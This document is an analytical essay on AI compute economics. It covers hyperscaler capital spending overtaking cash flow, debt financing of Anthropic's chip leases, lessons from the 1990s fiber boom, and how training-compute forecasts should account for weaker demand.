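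Many investors feared that developers would buy fewer chips if they could build and run good models with far fewer. Others expected them to buy more. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, cited Jevons and predicted that use of AI would soar as it became cheaper. Microsoft was spending tens of billions of dollars a year on data centers, so he had an interest in this being true.

Chip buyers did not cut back. By February 7, the four largest US cloud companies had announced plans for about $325 billion of capital expenditure in 2025, according to a news column that Zhang and colleagues cite. Nvidia's quarterly revenue almost tripled, from $39.3 billion in the quarter ending in January 2025 to $115.8 billion in the quarter ending in October 2026. The rent on an H100 chip also rose by 38% between October 2025 and March 2026.

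The pessimists were therefore wrong about chip sales for at least the next 21 months, but that doesn't prove Nadella was right about the reason. Jevons's argument applies only if customers pay less and then use more, and most of DeepSeek's rivals left their prices alone. On OpenRouter, posted prices barely moved in the eight weeks after R1's release. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost far more than DeepSeek's models, yet it earned over 80% of paid revenue there in early 2025 without changing its price. It lost most of that share only in late February, when Anthropic released a better model at a similar price.

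DeepSeek's models handled about 20% of OpenRouter's tokens at their peak in mid-2025, according to Demirer and colleagues. But the largest growth in AI revenue began late that year with coding agents, and most of it came from expensive models. Customers were paying for work that AI had previously done badly or not at all, so chip sales would probably have risen even if the elasticity of demand had been below 1.

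## What happens when companies build ahead of demand?

A company that wants AI chips for 2028 has to commit money well before it knows how many customers it will have. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that by the end of September 2026, Google had agreed to $924 billion of future purchases, more than four times its planned capital expenditure for the year. The agreements cover several years of equipment, energy and other supplies. If demand for AI falls short, Google will still owe most of that money unless its suppliers agree to change the terms.

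### The cost of guessing too high or too low

Suppose a developer can commit to a block of compute that costs $10 billion a year. With enough customers, the block would bring in $20 billion, so going without it would mean losing $10 billion of profit. Without those customers, the developer would have to rent the chips to someone else at a loss. The block is worth buying if:

*p × profit with customers > (1 − p) × loss without them*

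Here *p* is the probability that customers will need the block. If nobody wanted the spare chips, the purchase would make sense only if *p* was above 50%. If the developer could rent out the unused chips for $7 billion, it would lose only $3 billion, and the threshold would fall to 23%, so a sensible developer may buy compute that it probably won't need.

But developers are most likely to have spare chips when their competitors do too and rents are low. A developer that counted on $7 billion in rent might get $2 billion. The formula also treats a dollar lost the same as a dollar of missed profit, although a large enough loss can bankrupt a company. Amodei bought cautiously for that reason. As a result, Anthropic later had to rent short-term compute at much higher prices.

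Overbuilding would probably lead to low rents for chips more than to empty data centers. A one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion to build and equip but only $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI. At the ratio of chips to power in OpenAI's data centers, it would hold about 900,000 H100-equivalents, so operating each one would cost about 11 cents an hour. The owner would need to charge roughly 90 cents an hour to cover that and recover the upfront cost over six years, before interest. In a glut, an owner who could get only 30 cents would still lose less by renting out the chips than by switching them off.

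### Spending overtakes cash flow

Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows how quickly spending has grown, and what analysts expect next:

| Year | Capital expenditure | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $97 billion | |
| 2021 | $131 billion | +35% |
| 2022 | $159 billion | +21% |
| 2023 | $154 billion | −3% |
| 2024 | $241 billion | +56% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | +73% |
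| 2026 (expected) | $777 billion | +87% |
| 2027 (forecast) | About $1.1 trillion | About +42% |
| 2028 (forecast) | About $1.2 trillion | About +9% |
| 2029 (forecast) | About $1.1 trillion | About −8% |
| 2030 (forecast) | About $1.2 trillion | About +9% |

Vanguard doesn't name the companies, but its 2025 figure matches the total for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Other totals are higher because they include more companies or count leased equipment. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*, which includes Oracle and new long-term leases, gives a 2025 total of nearly $500 billion.

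Operating cash flow is the money a business takes in from customers minus its day-to-day costs. Subtracting capital expenditure leaves free cash flow, which a company can save or pay to shareholders. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that capital expenditure at Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle was growing about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow was growing about 23%. If both trends continued, capital expenditure would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, making free cash flow negative. Estimates ranged from the second to the fourth quarter, depending on the start date used for the cash flow trend.

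The five companies' capital expenditure overtook their operating cash flow in the second quarter, slightly earlier than the main projection, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). Over the first nine months of 2026, they spent $556.9 billion and took in $542.9 billion. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that they had $143.5 billion left over a year earlier. Capital expenditure had never before exceeded operating cash flow in records going back to 2011.

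Alphabet and Meta crossed much sooner than their own trends had implied. The third-quarter figures below come from 第一财经's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026), a Chinese news report:

| Company | When Epoch AI's trends crossed | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Mid-2026 | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | First quarter of 2027 | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | −$2.1 billion |
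| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | +$18.6 billion |

Some of Alphabet's deficit came from a $5.2 billion European fine and from building up an inventory of chips to sell. The total could turn positive again for a quarter, since Amazon collects much of its cash at the end of the year. But the projection was right about the direction and, if anything, too cautious.

The companies are still very profitable because accounting rules spread the cost of a chip over the years it is in use, but they need cash now. They cut share buybacks by 83%, to $13.6 billion in nine months, so they can't save much more that way. They also borrowed nearly $200 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $136 billion in all of 2025, according to Advisor Perspectives.

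If both of Epoch AI's trends continued for another year from the 2026 rates, the five companies would spend about $370 billion a year more than they took in. Borrowing at the pace of early 2026 could cover that gap. After a second year the gap would exceed $1 trillion, and it is much less clear that investors would fund it.

Capital expenditure doesn't include everything the companies have promised to pay for. Fitzgerald reports that Meta will own only 20% of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will rent the facilities starting in 2028 and 2029. Other investors supply most of the money because Meta has agreed to pay rent.

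Lenders are counting on much higher cash flow later. The investment firm Apollo notes in *Hyperscaler Credit Rests on One Consensus Assumption* that analysts expect hyperscalers' operating cash flow to rise from $600 billion to $2 trillion, which would take almost six years at 23% annual growth. The rating agency S&P expects six large builders, including SpaceX, to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (第一财经).

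### How lenders paid for Anthropic's chips

In November 2025, Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. It had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue at the time, so it could not have paid for this from sales. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt that other companies raised for the buildout, much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue surged.

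The chips are Google's Tensor Processing Units, which Broadcom helps make, and they need more than a gigawatt of power. AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for this deal, borrows money to buy racks of the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. It uses Anthropic's payments to repay the loans. If the payments stop, the lenders have a claim on the racks.

Funds managed by Apollo led the lending, with the investment firm Blackstone and several global banks. They committed $34.5 billion in three parts:

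| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's guarantee | Order of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury bonds | Yes | Before B |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | Last |

The B lenders receive 2.75 percentage points more interest than the A2 lenders because they take two extra risks. Broadcom's guarantee doesn't cover their losses, and they get nothing from a sale of the racks until the other lenders are repaid. Because the extra interest compensates them for both risks, Epoch AI treats it as an upper limit on the value of the guarantee. On the $24 billion A2 loan, 2.75 points would come to $660 million a year.

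The difference gives a rough idea of how likely lenders thought a default was. If B lenders expected to lose everything in a default, an extra 2.75 points would compensate them for about a 2.75% chance of default each year, or 13% over the five-year lease. Their actual estimate was probably lower, because lenders normally want more than their average expected loss, but it could have been higher if they expected to recover some of their money.

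Anthropic also needed space for the racks. Separate project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centers at five sites, with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. A company called Fluidstack will rent the buildings and supply the space to Anthropic. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google will cover part of the loss.

At one site, Lake Mariner, the developer TeraWulf's project companies borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75% for the buildings, which TeraWulf has promised to finish. Fluidstack has a ten-year lease and starts paying rent on each building when TeraWulf delivers it. Google can pay missed rent and take over the lease, or pay a termination fee that goes toward the debt. In return, Google received the right to acquire shares in TeraWulf.

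These contracts let companies build based on expected demand. Anthropic expects to sell more AI, so it promises years of payments. Lenders treat those promises as future income, and the project companies use the loans to buy chips and construct buildings before customers have paid for any of it. Suppliers' guarantees attract lenders who would otherwise have refused to lend a young company so much, or would have charged it more.

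### Where the losses would fall

Suppose Anthropic stopped paying when the full $34.5 billion was outstanding. Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. After a sale, the losses would depend on the price, because Broadcom's guarantee has a reported limit of $29 billion:

| Price of the racks | Broadcom pays | A lenders lose | B lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32 billion | Nothing | Nothing | $2.5 billion |
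| $15 billion | $15 billion | Nothing | $4.5 billion |
| Nothing | $29 billion | $1 billion | $4.5 billion |

The racks would have to sell for more than $30 billion, or 87% of the original debt, before the B lenders got anything back. In practice the sums at risk should be smaller, because the lenders release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive and Anthropic's payments reduce the debt over time.

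The guarantee works best if Anthropic fails for its own reasons, such as losing customers to OpenAI. Another developer would want the racks, and Broadcom would still have a healthy business. In a general slump, the racks would sell for little, and Broadcom would have to pay just as its own chip sales were falling. Google would be in a similar position because it supplies Anthropic with chips, owns part of the company and supports the rent on its data centers.

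The Anthropic deals are good evidence that lenders will fund a fast-growing developer backed by strong suppliers, but weaker evidence about smaller companies. Smaller companies' borrowing costs had soared by October, according to *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026).

After a default, someone would buy the racks cheaply and probably keep them running, so the compute stock might hardly change at first. The damage would come later, when lenders who had lost money refused to fund the next data centers or demanded much higher interest.

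### The fiber boom of the late 1990s

In the late 1990s, telecom companies borrowed heavily to lay optical fiber, thin strands of glass that carry data as pulses of light, across the United States and under the oceans. Many justified this by claiming that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would mean growing more than 12-fold a year. WorldCom, which owned one of the largest internet networks, promoted the figure, and a US Commerce Department report repeated it in 1998.

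The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, then at AT&T Labs, and K. G. Coffman checked the claim in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998). They found that traffic had grown about that fast in 1995 and 1996, when the web was spreading to the public, but by 1997 it was only doubling each year. Odlyzko later estimated that US internet networks carried 2,500 to 4,000 terabytes a month at the end of 1997 and 80,000 to 140,000 at the end of 2002, which fits traffic doubling every year.

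Doubling every year is fast, but it is very different from doubling every 100 days:

| Time from the end of 1997 | Traffic if it doubled every 100 days | Traffic if it doubled every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 13 times | 2 times |
| 2 years | 160 times | 4 times |
| 3 years | 2,000 times | 8 times |

The claim made almost any plan look modest, although no company built for a 2,000-fold increase. Several companies built competing networks on the same routes, each hoping to win a large share of the traffic.

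After the crash, widely quoted estimates put the share of installed fiber in use below 5%, which makes the mistake look bigger than it was. Digging a trench costs far more than the fiber in it, so a sensible company lays many spare strands at once. New equipment had also let companies send dozens of signals down one strand in different colors of light, so they needed far fewer strands.

With so much spare capacity, prices collapsed and many companies could not repay their debts. Global Crossing, which had built an undersea network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debt. WorldCom followed in July, after a huge accounting fraud was discovered. US telecom companies cut capital spending by roughly half between 2000 and 2003.

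Equipment makers lost money too, partly because they had helped finance their customers' purchases. Lucent, one of the largest, had promised customers about $8 billion in loans and guarantees by 2000. When the customers failed, Lucent lost future sales and the money it had lent. Broadcom's limit on the Anthropic deal is more than three times Lucent's total, before adjusting for inflation. However, Broadcom has to pay only if Anthropic defaults.

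Traffic kept growing through the crash. A network running at 3% of its capacity would fill in about five years if traffic doubled every year. Cheap capacity helped new services such as YouTube, which started in 2005. But most of the gains went to internet users and to new owners who had bought the networks for very little. In 2003, for example, the Singapore company ST Telemedia bought control of Global Crossing for $250 million.

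AI companies have much better evidence of demand than the fiber builders had. Cloud companies report sales every quarter, and most AI chips were in use in 2026, whereas most fiber had never carried any traffic. More worryingly, anyone who projects the coding boom of early 2026 several years ahead could repeat the fiber builders' mistake. The famous traffic figure had once been true, but companies based their plans on two exceptional years and took too long to notice that growth had slowed.

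The AI buildout is also larger than the telecom boom. Telecom investment peaked at about 1.2% of US economic output in 2000, while data center spending may rise from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.1% in 2027, according to Apollo's chief economist, Torsten Slok (cited by 鲍 in *Apollo首席经济学家：AI烧钱速度创历史之最*). Slok's measure probably overstates the US boom, since hyperscalers also build abroad. In the national accounts, US investment in computers, telecom equipment and data center buildings reached 2.5% of output in the third quarter of 2026, up from an average of 1.3% between 2009 and 2024 (Klein 2026, *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*).

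### Chips lose value faster than fiber

A strand of fiber can lie unused for ten years and still be valuable, and its owner can make it faster by replacing the equipment at each end. An unused chip loses value as newer chips improve. If computing speed per dollar grows by a factor of 1.49 each year, a new chip after five years offers about seven times as much computation for the same money. The old chip would then be worth at most 14% of what it cost, and less if it used more electricity for the same work.

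Companies record this loss as depreciation. Servers and networking equipment made up about 65% of Alphabet's investment in technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and Alphabet assumes they will generally last six years. If that share holds for all $51.4 billion of its capital expenditure, Alphabet spent about $33 billion on such equipment, and depreciation would reduce its profits by $5.6 billion a year. If the equipment were useful for only three years, the annual cost would be $11 billion.

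If a company depreciates a chip evenly over six years, the chip is still worth half its original value on the company's books after three. By then, the same computation from a new chip would cost only 30% as much. So the company's reported profits may be too high while it is buying many chips, and it may have to write off part of their value later.

During a shortage, though, old chips can hold their value well. CoreWeave raised its prices for older chips in 2026. According to Thoelcke, its chief executive expected Nvidia chips bought in 2023 to earn more in 2027 than in any of the previous four years. Alphabet's six-year assumption looks reasonable, or even cautious, as long as new chips are this hard to get. It would look much worse in a glut, when a company could choose between cheap new chips and cheap old ones.

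The buildings and power connections last longer than the chips. Alphabet spends the remaining 35% on data centers and expects their parts to last seven to 40 years. After a slump, a new owner could fill an existing building with better chips, much as telecom companies attached new equipment to old fiber.

The rapid aging of chips would also shorten a glut. If companies stopped ordering chips, the existing ones would become outdated or break within several years and need replacing. Fiber companies, by contrast, had to wait for traffic to grow enough to fill their networks.

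### The fall in AI shares

The Nasdaq Composite, a stock index with many technology companies, reached a record on October 6, 2026. A month later it was almost 12% lower, and investors had reacted badly to several companies' spending.

Meta's shares fell 7% on October 22, after it reported higher sales than analysts expected but raised the lower end of its spending forecast. Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, took this as a sign that investors were growing more skeptical, which matters because the boom now depends on their cash. Meta still had over $82 billion in cash and securities. Ma reports that the company then announced plans to raise $95 billion by selling shares.

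A week after Meta's fall, Alphabet's shares lost about 12%, their worst day on record. Google Cloud's revenue had doubled in a year, but Alphabet's free cash flow was negative for the second quarter in a row. Weak advertising sales and losses on its investments also contributed, so AI spending doesn't fully explain the fall. Investors reacted better to Microsoft, which could still pay for its data centers from its own cash flow.

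The largest drop came on November 5, two days after the Democrats' midterm victory raised the prospect of limits on data center construction. The Nasdaq fell 5.5%, Nvidia 9.3% and its competitor AMD 17.3%, according to AP's *Brutal AI stock sell-off sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). High borrowing costs also contributed. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) cites an estimate by analysts at the bank UBS that construction pauses could threaten about 30% of the US data center capacity due in 2028. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record.

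None of this required customers to use less AI. A share's price depends on the profits that investors expect and on the return they could get elsewhere. In a simple model:

*value = next year's profit ÷ (required return − growth rate of profit)*

A company that will earn $5 billion in profit next year, with profit growing 4% a year, is worth $125 billion if investors require an 8% return. If interest rates rise and investors require 9%, its value falls 20% to $100 billion, even though it has the same customers. A limit on construction can also lower a chipmaker's expected sales, even if people want as much AI as before.

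The companies' customers were spending much more. In the third quarter, cloud revenue grew 39% year over year at Amazon, 48% at Microsoft and 103% at Google, according to 第一财经, though some of Google's growth came from selling chips. Oracle's shares were down 34.4% for the year in mid-November, even though it was renting out nearly all its chips. CoreWeave's shares rose 30.8% in the week around its results but were still down 23.4% for the year.

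Apollo's *Slowing Token Spend Shows Compute Demand Isn’t Unlimited* also points to slower growth in customers' spending on AI models, and suggests that their demand for compute may be unlimited only when it is effectively free. This slowdown is better evidence about demand than any share price. But spending was still growing, and prices per token were falling.

A fall in share prices can reduce construction even if demand is strong. A company whose share price has halved must sell twice as many shares to raise the same amount. Lenders may also see the fall as a warning and charge higher interest. This affects CoreWeave much sooner than Microsoft, which sold $25 billion of bonds in late October.

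### Revised spending plans

The four largest hyperscalers hardly changed their own plans during the autumn:

| Company | Planned spending for 2026, as of October | Change since July | Change since January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | None | Up $20 billion |
| Google | $195–205 billion | None | Up $20 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | Lower end up $5 billion | Lower end up $20 billion, upper end up $10 billion |
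| Microsoft | $170 billion | Down $5 billion | Up by at most about $30 billion (the January figure was an estimate) |

Microsoft's $5 billion reduction happened because suppliers delivered capacity late, not because demand weakened. Amazon said it would spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Google expected a significant increase. Fitzgerald thought the four would probably spend $1 trillion together that year. In mid-October, TrendForce forecast that nine large cloud companies, including four in China, would spend more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, up from $957 billion in 2026 (EconoTimes, *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion*, 2026).

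Forecasts fell much further for neoclouds, smaller companies like CoreWeave that mainly rent out AI chips, than for hyperscalers like Microsoft and Amazon. Bloomberg Intelligence cut its estimate of neocloud spending through 2030 from $1.27 trillion to about $755 billion, but lowered its data center spending forecasts by only 11% for Microsoft and 2% for Amazon. It now expects combined spending by the two groups to grow about 40% in 2027 but less than 10% in 2028, according to the Taiwanese news report *新型態雲端資本支出預測大砍近四成* (蕃新聞, 2026).

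Bloomberg Intelligence blamed the cuts mainly on trouble with construction, permits and financing, so they are not good evidence that customers want less AI. The cuts do suggest that the neoclouds' expansion had depended on easy borrowing.

### A healthy slowing, or the start of a contraction?

Ed Yardeni, a veteran market analyst, thinks limits on money, power and political support could make the boom last longer. If capital is harder to get, companies have to choose their projects more carefully and are less likely to overbuild. He expects the hyperscalers to keep their access to financing. Ma reports that the consultancy Oxford Economics considers a nationwide pause on data centers unlikely and thinks slower construction would relieve inflation by reducing demand for chips.

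The fiber boom lends some support to Yardeni's argument. If lenders had become cautious in 1998, telecom companies would have laid less unused fiber and fewer of them would have gone bankrupt. But tighter credit helps only if it stops the worst projects. It can also stop a useful data center because its owner has a lot of debt, while a company with plenty of cash builds a bad one.

Capital Economics, another consultancy, expects AI investment to grow more slowly in 2027 and fall in 2028. It doesn't expect the fall to cause a US recession if demand for AI services holds up, because long construction schedules would spread out the decline and much of the equipment is imported. It estimates that a pullback would take about 0.3 percentage points off US growth, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). Taiwan and South Korea,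 which supply much of the equipment, would suffer more.

Slok's more severe warning is that the faster investment rises as a share of the economy, the more damage it can do if it falls equally fast. By Slok's figures, data center spending is rising by about 0.85 percentage points of economic output a year, compared with 0.5 in the fastest years of the housing boom and 0.15 in the telecom boom. Slok's firm, Apollo, has lent heavily to AI projects, so it is unlikely to be exaggerating the risk to attract business. But Slok's figures don't measure how likely a reversal is, only how much harm it could do.

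By early December 2026, the evidence favored slower growth in spending over a contraction. The largest companies still planned to spend more in 2027, their customers were still buying more, and the sharpest forecast cuts were for the companies most dependent on debt. Even so, expected growth had dropped so far that a modest disappointment could turn it negative by 2028. Apollo's *Peak Growth in AI Capex May Be Behind Us* makes the same point about higher financing costs and political opposition.

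A contraction would show up late in spending figures, because much of the money for 2027 goes to projects that companies began earlier. New loans would probably give an earlier warning. If lenders stopped lending without a supplier's guarantee, or wanted far more than the 8.5% they accepted for Anthropic's chips, it would show they had less confidence in future customers, even while companies were still installing chips in data centers already under construction.

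## How should forecasts of training compute allow for demand?

By late 2026, analysts expected hyperscalers' spending to grow much more slowly by 2028. Most published forecasts of training compute predate that expectation, and assume either that spending will follow its past trend or that chip manufacturing capacity will determine how fast compute grows. To allow for weaker demand, a forecaster has to estimate how much a slowdown in spending would slow the growth of the largest training runs, and how soon.

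### What existing forecasts assume about spending

The simplest method is to extend the trend. In its 2025 report, Epoch AI assumed that training compute would keep growing 4.6× a year until 2030, and allowed for demand with three scenarios. The low scenario has a $30 billion cluster. The middle one has a $200 billion cluster, and revenue grows about as fast as investment. In the high one, investors expect trillions of dollars of revenue within a decade and pay for a $1 trillion cluster. With the same chips, the most expensive cluster would have 33 times the computing power of the cheapest, and most of that difference comes from investors' expectations.

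Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines capped spending on a single training run at 1% of US economic output, which would be about $330 billion in 2026. A run uses only part of a cluster's working life, so even a run on a $200 billion cluster would cost well below the cap. The cap prevents absurd forecasts for distant years but does little to account for a shortage of customers before then.

Epoch AI's GATE model instead calculates the best amount to invest, given what automation would add to the economy. The result was an immediate investment of $25 trillion, more than 25 times what companies were spending per year in 2026. Epoch AI calls this dubious. Investors don't know the returns in advance, and the model makes little allowance for the years it takes to build power plants and chip factories. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in 2024, investors and chipmakers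 reacted with disbelief.

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, started from supply. The forecast accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Dean expected chips to become 1.35× as efficient each year and production to grow 1.65×, limited by packaging and memory, so that world compute would grow about 2.25× a year. The leading company would also increase its share of the total by 1.5× a year, which brings its growth to 3.4×. Demand enters only as an assumption that the company's revenue would roughly triple every year. Many of these numbers have held up well:

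| | Dean's forecast, April 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| World compute, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | About 20 million sold |
| Leading company's revenue, 2026 | $45 billion | Anthropic: $33 billion in nine months |
| Leading company's compute spending, 2026 | $40 billion | OpenAI: about $50 billion planned |
| Largest training run finished by early 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on public record |

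Dean was close on chips, revenue and spending but eight times too high on training compute, judging by the largest known training run. Companies keep most runs secret, so a larger one may exist. Dean had assumed that the leading company would use 40% of its compute for training runs. A forecast can be right about demand but wrong about training compute if developers use their chips differently than expected.

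Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute on LessWrong, expected limits on funding to slow the growth of training compute. In 2025, Nesov calculated that the cost of a frontier training system was rising 2.35× a year and would reach $140 billion in 2028, which seemed barely affordable. At that rate, it would reach $770 billion in 2030, which Nesov thought nobody would pay unless AI had become far more useful. If spending stayed flat, Nesov expected training compute to grow only 1.4× a year. After growing about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, it would take until about 2050 to grow by that factor again.

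Nesov's approach accounts for demand most directly, but it depends on guessing the most that investors will pay. The guess may have been too low for the industry as a whole, since combined spending by all companies was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. However, no single training system cost close to $140 billion.

### Longer lead times

Spending can also slow while investors remain optimistic. The lead time of an investment is the time from deciding on it to having its results in use. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that lead times get longer as developers grow, because each increase in scale requires them to build something slower:

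| What the developer needs | Scale of investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| An upgraded chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

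Few investors would pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, because overestimating the returns would be ruinous. Most pay for perhaps a tenfold expansion, wait until customers are using the resulting models, and then decide about the next one. If each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time, investors wait longer with each expansion for the evidence they need.

OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that amount was growing about 2.2× a year. At that rate, the company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI estimated that longer lead times would delay this to around 2035.

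The five-year delay looks too long. Growth from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 1.8 tenfold steps. If the first step takes one extra year and the remaining 0.8 of a step is delayed at a rate of two years per step, the total delay is about 2.6 years, which gives 2033. Epoch AI may have counted the steps in computation, which rises faster than its cost because chips improve. In its caveats, Epoch AI mentions eight months per step, not a year, and allows that four months is plausible.

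The slowdown was not visible in 2026 spending. If OpenAI's compute spending had grown 2.2× a year, it would have risen from an annual rate of $13 billion in mid-2025 to about $29 billion in mid-2026, but the company planned to spend $50 billion in 2026. By You's estimate, Anthropic's spending was growing even faster, at 4× a year. Hyperscalers' capital expenditure was also growing faster than in 2025.

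Anthropic obtained compute with almost no lead time by renting Colossus 1, which already existed. This increased Anthropic's compute without adding to the world's. Lenders also financed data centers before anyone knew how much the facilities would earn, because Broadcom and Google guaranteed some of the payments. So investors do not always wait for the last expansion to pay off before funding the next, at least during a boom.

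The physical delays are harder to avoid, as the shortages of memory and gas turbines showed. Epoch AI's longest lead times also apply to investments several times what OpenAI or Anthropic spent in 2026. The years 2027 to 2029 will test the argument better, because further growth will then depend on new factories.

### Taking a larger share of the world's chips

Even with strong demand, OpenAI and Anthropic will eventually run out of other companies' chips to take over. In Epoch AI's example, they start with 20% of the world's AI compute, and theirs quadruples every year while the world's triples:

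*share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t*

The share is 36% after two years, 63% after four and 84% after five. Soon after that, their growth has to fall from 4× to 3× a year, even though customers want as much AI as before.

The result is based on the two companies growing a third faster than the world total. If they instead grew a third faster than everyone else, they would have 51% of that total after five years.

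Other users' compute growth would slow sooner. Their compute could grow 2.75-fold in the first year of the example but only 28% in the fifth, because the two leaders, OpenAI and Anthropic, would by then be taking nearly all the new chips. Advertising companies and cloud providers that run open-weight models would not give up chips unless the leaders outbid them, so the argument already depends on very strong demand for the leaders' products. If customers keep moving routine work to open-weight models that other companies run, the leaders' share may level off far below 80%.

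The limit could also arrive sooner if more developers grow quickly. The five leading developers together had about 38% of working AI compute at the end of 2025. If each developer's compute grew a third faster than the total, their combined share would reach 80% around mid-2028.

### Three paths for spending

The computation a company buys each year is its spending multiplied by how much computation a dollar buys. Suppose price-performance rises 1.3× a year, roughly the historical rate that Epoch AI uses in its analysis of compute shares. After four years, yearly purchases have grown by:

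*(growth in spending × 1.3)⁴*

If compute per dollar grows 1.3× a year and spending triples every year, compute grows by a factor of 3.9⁴, or about 230, over four years. If spending rises 25% a year, the factor is 1.625⁴, or about 7. If spending is flat, it is 1.3⁴, or about 3. At the faster rate of 1.49× in Epoch AI's dashboard, the factors would be about 400, 12 and 5.

To see what happens to the compute stock, we also need to know how many chips are already working. New installations grew about 2.7-fold in 2025. If they had been growing at that rate for years, the stock would equal about 1.6 years of purchases at the latest rate. Ignoring chips that wear out, the three paths then look like this:

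| Yearly spending | Computation bought in the fourth year | Compute stock after four years |
|---|---|---|
| Triples each year | 230 times the starting amount | 195 times as large |
| Rises 25% a year | 7 times | 11 times |
| Stays flat | 3 times | 6 times |

The stock of compute keeps growing when spending is flat because each year's chips add to those already installed. It grows 81% in the first year, 58% in the second, 48% in the third and 42% in the fourth, and the growth rate slowly approaches 30% a year. The stock grows fastest at first because it is small compared with a year's purchases. A company that stopped increasing its budget in 2027 could therefore have almost three times as much compute two years later.

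The fastest path can't last four years. A developer that spends $50 billion a year would end up spending $4 trillion, and worldwide AI investment would rise from $1 trillion to $81 trillion, which is most of the world's economic output. Analysts expect the hyperscalers' capital expenditure to grow at a rate between the two slower paths, from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.2 trillion in 2030. That would buy about 4.4 times as much computation a year if all of it went to AI.

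Weak demand could also make chips cheaper. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so its products cost it about a quarter of what customers pay. If a slump cut that margin to 50%, its prices would halve, and a fixed chip budget would buy twice as many chips. That doubling would equal more than two and a half years of progress at 1.3× a year, but it could happen only once, and chips are only part of a data center's cost.

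### Moving chips into training

A developer whose stock of chips is growing slowly can still enlarge its training runs by giving them a larger share of those chips. Suppose its largest run uses 5% of its compute, and it wants that run to grow 5× a year on flat spending. After two years, the run has to be 25 times as large, but the stock has grown only 2.9-fold, so the run's share has to rise from 5% to 44%. A year later the share would need to be 147%, which is impossible. Epoch AI similarly estimated, in its work on lead times, that developers could keep increasing training compute 5× a year for one or two years after their investment slowed.

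Chips that serve users can supply only a small part of this. Moving all of them into research would have doubled OpenAI's research compute in 2025, which is equivalent to only about five months of growth at 5× a year. Anthropic uses a smaller share of its chips to serve customers, so it would gain two or three months.

Most of the chips for a larger run would have to come from experiments and smaller training runs. Researchers use experiments to find better algorithms, so a developer could keep its largest runs on trend for two years and then have fewer algorithmic improvements to put into the next one.

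During a slump in demand, a developer might briefly train larger models on chips that customers had stopped using. A rise in training compute would then be a misleading sign of strong demand.

### Claude models under 10²⁶ FLOP

According to IT之家, Anthropic disclosed in December that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and Sam McCandlish said then that outsiders had generally overestimated the figure. Outsiders had overestimated Anthropic's training compute before. Anthropic said in a note relayed by Willison (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, though it expected later models to be much bigger.

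The statement is compatible with the trend in the largest training runs. Grok 4 used about 25 times as much compute as GPT-4 and came out a little over two years later, which is growth of about 4× a year. But a Claude model that took just under 10²⁶ FLOP, more than three years after GPT-4, used at most five times as much compute, which is growth of 1.6× a year or less. A developer could evidently advance the frontier in 2026 without increasing training compute as fast as the trend.

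This also affects forecasts of the number of large models. Epoch AI's middle scenario has about 30 notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, and its low scenario has about 10. Anthropic's disclosure makes the lower number more plausible, but Epoch AI had based that scenario on disappointing progress and a plateau in investment, neither of which happened. A forecaster who saw only the small training runs might have wrongly concluded that demand was weak.

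Nesov responded by lowering several estimates, as the comments on backslashN's post show. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's next frontier run, due to start in January 2027, would initially use 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP and now guesses 1.5 × 10²⁷. The two figures assume different number formats, so they aren't perfectly comparable. Still, with growth of 5× a year, a fourfold error would delay the trend by only about ten months.

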